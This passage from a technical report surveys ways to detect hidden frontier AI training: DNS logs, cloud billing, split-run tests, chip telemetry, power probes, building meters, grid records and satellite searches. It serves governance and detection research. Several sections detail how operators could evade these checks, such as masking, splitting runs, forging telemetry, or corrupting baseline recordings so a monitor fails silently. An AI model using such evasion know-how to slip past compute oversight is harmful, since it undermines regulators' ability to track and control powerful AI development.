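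A cloud tenant can keep the domain names it looks up out of the provider's resolver logs, but it can't erase the provider's records of its rental, storage and network traffic. So hiding its DNS lookups gains the tenant little if the provider is willing to search those records for signs of training.

A provider that trains a model in secret can leave its own cluster out of the resolver logs or never create the logs. A regulator that receives only the remaining entries cannot tell from them that others are missing. Test accounts could reveal a careless search of customers' records, but they would not help much here, because the provider could report every test account correctly and omit only its own machines.

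The regulator could compare the provider's logs with those of authoritative servers outside its control. If an outside server had logged queries from the provider's resolver that were missing from the provider's logs, the regulator would need an explanation. But this check works only for lookups that leave the provider's network, and a secret training run may not need any.

### Careless and hurried operators

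The usual reply is that many operators will not bother to hide well, and evidence from cryptocurrency mining gives this some support. Of the 2,235 Monero-mining campaigns that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil studied, only 1.1% used aliases and 3% used relays. Both were more common among the 15 highest-earning campaigns, where four (26.7%) used aliases and three (20%) used relays, but at least eight used neither.

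However, the sample probably exaggerates how careless miners are. The researchers generally counted a program as malware only if at least ten antivirus products had flagged it, so campaigns that hid successfully were less likely to appear. Criminals also have to manage software on thousands of other people's machines, whereas a trainer can configure a whole cluster from one place.

AI companies have shown some signs of carelessness too. Anthropic says that accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in step, and that details of some requests led to individual researchers. Details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic released a new model while it was observing MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

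These companies used relays but were in a hurry and made mistakes, and a developer hiding a training run might also make mistakes. A new company renting 360 machines and leaving every tool on its default settings could produce the burst of lookups described earlier. But Anthropic caught the three companies because it ran the service they used and could read their requests. A DNS sensor near their machines might have recorded only the names of the resellers.

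## Other evidence of hidden training: cloud accounts, chip telemetry and power

A cloud provider is well placed to detect a tenant's hidden training run because it controls the machines and bills for every hour of their use. If the provider won't help, or is itself hiding a run, investigators may be able to use power meters, satellite images and other physical evidence.

### What providers already record

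Heim and colleagues used interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers to list the records that these companies keep:

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a tenant falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment card, addresses used to log in | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
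| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by changing the workload, probably at some cost in speed |
| Machine measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, in the same way |
| Contents of the work | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

A provider can use its billing records to estimate how much computing a tenant had available. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours of use and the share of peak speed achieved in practice. Heim and colleagues, who call this "compute accounting", estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. The earlier assumption of 4 x 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip gives about 32,000 chips for the same period. Because two reasonable estimates can differ by a factor of almost two, a provider should start asking questions well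 below the legal threshold.

The estimate is an upper limit for any single run, since the tenant may have used the chips for hundreds of small experiments or for inference. Cluster measurements can help to distinguish a large training run from these other uses. Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to keep their chips busy at a fairly constant level, exchange data between machines in regular patterns and have little outside traffic. The six commercial providers they interviewed often already collected such measurements to improve their services.

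Automatic classification was less mature when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024. Classifiers had reached 95% accuracy on a public set of AI jobs, but researchers had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing, then checking the declarations against the measurements.

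### Detecting a run split into parts

A tenant who splits a run hides its total size from each provider. Seferis and Fist argue that providers could still detect the run by pooling their records. They distinguish three kinds of compute structuring:

- **Sequential:** the developer trains in stages, using a different account or provider for each, and passes the partly trained model along.
- **Disaggregated:** several accounts train copies of the model at the same time and exchange updates, as in low-communication training.
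- **Masking:** the developer adds other activity to make training look like inference or a job unrelated to AI, such as a weather simulation.

Their proposal assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs and that developers want to finish a run within about 18 months. It also assumes that the providers measure each job's computing and data traffic, check their customers' identities, and share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator. This sharing exists only in part, and the authors consider it more a political problem than a technical one. The time limit defines success, because they think a developer who needs three years or more will have fallen too far behind to be a threat.

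Detection has two steps:

1. The provider calculates each job's total operations, its operations per second and the data rate between its machines. It labels the job "training" if the customer declares it as such or if all three figures exceed set limits. If only one or two do, the label is "potentially training".
2. For each customer, the provider or regulator adds up the jobs that might be training. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging more than a set amount of data. If the total compute or the average speed is too high, it inspects the customer.

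Suppose a developer splits a run of 10^26 FLOP into ten consecutive jobs of 10^25, each below a reporting threshold of 10^26. Seferis and Fist suggest a first-step limit of about 10^24 total operations, so all ten jobs go on to the second step, where they add up to 10^26.

The speed limit would catch many other customers too. It has to be low enough that a reportable run below it would take at least three years, or about 9.5 x 10^7 seconds. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, this gives

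10^26 / (9.5 x 10^7) = about 1.1 x 10^18 FLOP per second,

or roughly 2,600 chips. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, the limit would be about 260 chips, which fit in 33 machines. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections as the price of missing fewer runs, and they expect few companies to be able to afford frontier training. That is a reasonable defence of a limit of 2,600 chips, but many more companies can afford 260.

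They also argue that masking cannot defeat the method, because a tenant can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs. The argument is persuasive for total compute, but a large inference service can exceed the same limits, so the method still needs a way to distinguish training from inference.

Split runs could also escape detection if identity checks fail to reveal that two accounts belong to the same customer, because the second step starts from one customer's jobs. The limit on data exchange is also hard to set. Seferis and Fist would set it a few orders of magnitude below the amount that ordinary training exchanges. In the earlier 100-billion-parameter example, ordinary training exchanged 173,000 terabytes in 100 days, so a limit a thousand times lower would be 173 terabytes. That would catch the low-communication version, which exchanged 346 terabytes, but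 miss the compressed version, which exchanged 86. A limit of 17 terabytes would catch both, but it would also flag more backup services and video companies.

The paper acknowledges that its method fails if the parts of a training run need almost no contact with each other. A developer might, for example, train specialised parts of a model separately and join them at the end. Researchers had shown this only at scales far below the largest models. The paper covers all these scenarios by reasoning alone and includes no test of the method on cloud records, so the method's false-alarm rate is unknown.

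### Readings from the chips

The structuring test would work better if providers could tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tried to do this with telemetry, the readings a chip produces about its own condition. They collected nine readings once a second, including power use, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. Collecting them doesn't slow the chip or reveal the tenant's code or data.

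The data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, about 117 chip-hours in total. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of which the researchers had disguised. The rest were inference and other work such as graphics rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Using 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

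The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. Each time, they tested it on a kind of disguise that they had left out of its training data, to see how it would handle an unfamiliar one. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, on machines with up to eight chips. It caught 43 to 87% of the hardest disguises, which ran on single chips and were designed by people who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked.

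After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught that disguise every time. A real provider would have trouble repeating this because it would rarely get examples of the disguises that had fooled it.

Training is hard to hide partly because it uses so much energy. Inference runs data through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the model and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as running inference on it. But a provider does not know how much text a tenant has processed, and a busy inference service can use as much energy as a training run, so the classifier also has to rely on how the readings change over time.

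At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 88 of the 2,880 30-second windows from a chip that runs inference all day. A provider would therefore have to combine many windows before suspecting anyone. The classifier would also flag nearly every tenant who trains lawfully, so someone would still have to compare the results with the list of reported runs.

An operator that controls the hardware could falsify these readings. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari call for readings that the operator's software cannot change, a signed connection to the regulator, and a monitoring program that the operator cannot replace. Whether engineers can build all three is still an open problem.

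### Sensors on the power cable

A regulator that doesn't trust the chip's own readings could attach a sensor to its power cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million samples a second. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a short drop in power each time the software updated the model's parameters.

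The study also included 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four strategies. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of them, even though the data used to build it excluded the strategy being tested. Under the fourth, it detected 48 to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, so a 100-day run on the same chips would take about 140 to 325 days.

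*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a different test on the same type of chip. Kimpson recorded the current only during work that an operator might declare, namely reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor raises an alarm when the current no longer resembles these recordings, so unlike a classifier taught to recognize training, it needs no examples of hidden training.

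The recordings lasted 23.4 hours in total. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 training episodes hidden within declared inference, typically after three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That last figure mostly reflects an idle chip, which ran inference for only about 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but with so little data the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, a cluster of 2,900 chips would produce about 7,900 a day. A monitor for a whole cluster would therefore have to combine evidence from many chips, which Kimpson did not test. The experiment also used a tiny AI model, with 168 million parameters.

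An alarm means that the chip did something the operator had not declared. This might be training, but undeclared work unrelated to AI, such as plain matrix multiplication, also set off the monitor. The method depends heavily on the original recordings, and Kimpson found two ways in which they could go wrong:

- **A loud failure:** when the recordings left out idle time altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. An inspector would quickly notice the mistake.
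- **A silent failure:** when Kimpson used idle time to set the alarm threshold but left it out of the examples of normal work, the threshold rose too high. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

An operator could deliberately make the monitor fail silently by training while the inspector makes the recordings, so the inspector has to control how they are made. The inspector should also spread them over several days, because in one check a monitor using recordings from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. The inspector should also test the monitor from time to time by running known training. The silently failing monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training, while the working one flagged all of it. However, a monitor may detect ordinary training in this test and still miss a disguised run that looks more like the declared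 work.

### A meter on the whole building

Attaching a probe to every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one meter on a data centre's power supply could detect training instead. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results. The building's power use rises and falls with this cycle, about once a second. Inference has no shared cycle because requests arrive at different times.

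The speed of the cycle drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses track of it. Kimpson and colleagues used a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It divides a recording into short frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and finds the strongest sequence of frequencies that changes only slowly from frame to frame. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

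The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Most commercial electricity meters in the United States record only every 15 minutes or every hour, so a regulator would have to install its own.

A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent data centre, since a day has 288 such periods. The researchers therefore also tested a rule that combines a whole day's results and has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The most effective disguise hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the daily rule still caught 87% of the disguised runs. Nearly all the remaining runs would have gone undetected however long the regulator watched.

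If this disguise required 93% more compute, as it did in the small-scale tests, a developer at the EU threshold would need about 5,600 chips for 100 days instead of 2,900. The extra chips needed to disguise the run's power use would make it easier to find in rental or sales records.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the power data came from a computer model of a data centre. Published measurements support the training part of the model, but the researchers designed the inference part and did not check it against real data. Some lawful work, such as processing documents in regular batches, could produce a similar power cycle. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the cycle, and a data centre might install them anyway to protect the grid.

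On a public cloud, the power meter could not identify which tenant was training, and any lawful training run in the building could trigger it. The meter is better suited to a site whose operator claims to run only inference.

### Searching for unknown sites

Meters and probes are useful only if the regulator knows where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre can be before a search is likely to miss it. They measured size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that together would have the same computing power as the data centre.

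A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building that size and is visible in satellite images. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and hotels. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. In one cited test of automatic image analysis, the software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

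Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. With concealment, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection. They base the 10,000 figure on a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Large training runs can fall below these limits. A 100-day run at the EU threshold needs only about 2,900 chips, so a satellite search could easily miss it. A run ten times larger needs 29,000 chips for 100 days, but a developer willing to wait 290 days could do it with 10,000.

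Sales records can narrow the search. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 300 clusters of 2,900 chips.

Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* considers a run spread over sites of 16 chips. Each site uses about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load of at least 50 kilowatts, only six used power that steadily. A hidden site with its own meter would therefore stand out.

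Utilities have found similar loads before. In 2018, a utility in Washington State identified cryptocurrency miners in homes by looking for sustained jumps in electricity use. BC Hydro in Canada cut electricity theft by more than 80%, partly by comparing the power sent down each line with the total on customers' meters. Many of the thieves were growing cannabis at sites that each used about as much power as 16 AI chips. But comparing lines with meters detects only unmetered electricity, so it would miss an AI site whose power is metered.

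A site is much harder to find if it shares a meter with a larger business, and inspectors would then have to visit businesses at random. By the study's estimate, the 130 or so sites needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP could be anywhere among 235,000 possible hosts. If inspectors visit a share p of the hosts, the chance of missing all 130 sites is about

(1 - p)^130.

To bring this down to 5%, they would have to visit 2.3% of the hosts, or about 2,700 a year for two years. A smaller run of 10^25 FLOP would be harder to find because it would need only 13 sites. Finding at least one of them with the same certainty would take about 24,000 visits a year, not far below the roughly 30,000 that America's workplace-safety agency carries out.

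These numbers are based on three assumptions: an inspector never overlooks the chips on a visit, each host uses at least five times as much power as the hidden site, and the law requires even 16-chip clusters to be registered.

### Where DNS records could still help

DNS clues are more useful once other evidence has narrowed the search, as in the example of the 200 largest renters. This holds only if the lookups don't just reflect the same facts as the other records.

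Resolver logs might help date the start of a training run. Rental records show when a tenant received its chips, but the tenant may have spent weeks testing them before training began. Suppose a company says that it started training in May, but the logs show all 360 of its machines looking up the same software sites within minutes of each other on 1 March. If a run that needed 100 uninterrupted days to reach the EU threshold had started that day, it would have crossed the threshold around 9 June. The burst of lookups might have been only a test, so the regulator would have to compare it with records of how busy the chips were.

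DNS records may also survive from before anyone was suspicious, whereas a power sensor collects data only after someone installs it. This advantage is greatest for public names, such as the address of an inference service, because commercial collections keep those records for years. The resolver logs in the example would exist only if the tenant had turned on logging or the provider had kept its own logs.

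DNS records could also link accounts that one customer holds under different names, a case where the test for compute structuring works poorly. If machines in two such accounts look up the same private software store, under a domain that almost nobody else uses, the regulator has a reason to add the accounts' computing together. It would need logs from both providers, or from the domain's operator if the machines' own addresses reached the operator's server. The accounts might only share a contractor, so the regulator should also compare payments and data traffic.

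DNS lookups might also contradict a tenant's declaration. If a tenant claims to render films but hundreds of its machines look up an AI logging service after every restart, that would justify asking the tenant for an explanation. It would not justify an accusation, since a film company may also train small models.

### Comparing the methods

Comparing the chips' power use with declared work seems the most suitable way to detect training that a provider is itself hiding, provided the regulator controls both the sensors and the original recordings. So far, this has worked only on a single chip.

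| Method | What it detects | Whose cooperation it needs | Which cases it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and identity records | Tenants with enough chips for a reportable run | The cloud provider's | A tenant with one account; a split run if providers can match identities | Tenants use false identities, or use the chips for other work |
| Structuring test | Jobs that could add up to one large run | Several providers', and usually a regulator's | A split run | The parts exchange very little data, or nobody links the accounts |
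| Chip telemetry | Training on particular chips | The hardware operator's | Tenants; a provider's own run or a private data centre only with tamper-resistant chips | The operator forges readings, or the classifier meets a new disguise |
| Current probes | Training, or work the operator did not declare | The site operator's, for physical access | All four, if the regulator can reach the chips | The original recordings are incomplete or corrupted; nobody has tested a large cluster |
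| Building power meter | The regular cycle of a large training run | The site operator's | A provider's own run or a private data centre, mainly at sites declared as inference only | Batteries smooth the load, or lawful work has a similar cycle |
| Electricity-grid records | Unusually steady power use | The utility's | A private data centre, including small sites | A larger business shares the meter, or the site generates its own power |
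| Satellite images | Large data centres | Nobody's | A private data centre | The site is small or concealed |
| DNS records | Lookups of particular names | The resolver operator's, to identify a tenant | A tenant with one account; sometimes a split run | The cluster makes few outside lookups, or the records do not identify the sender |
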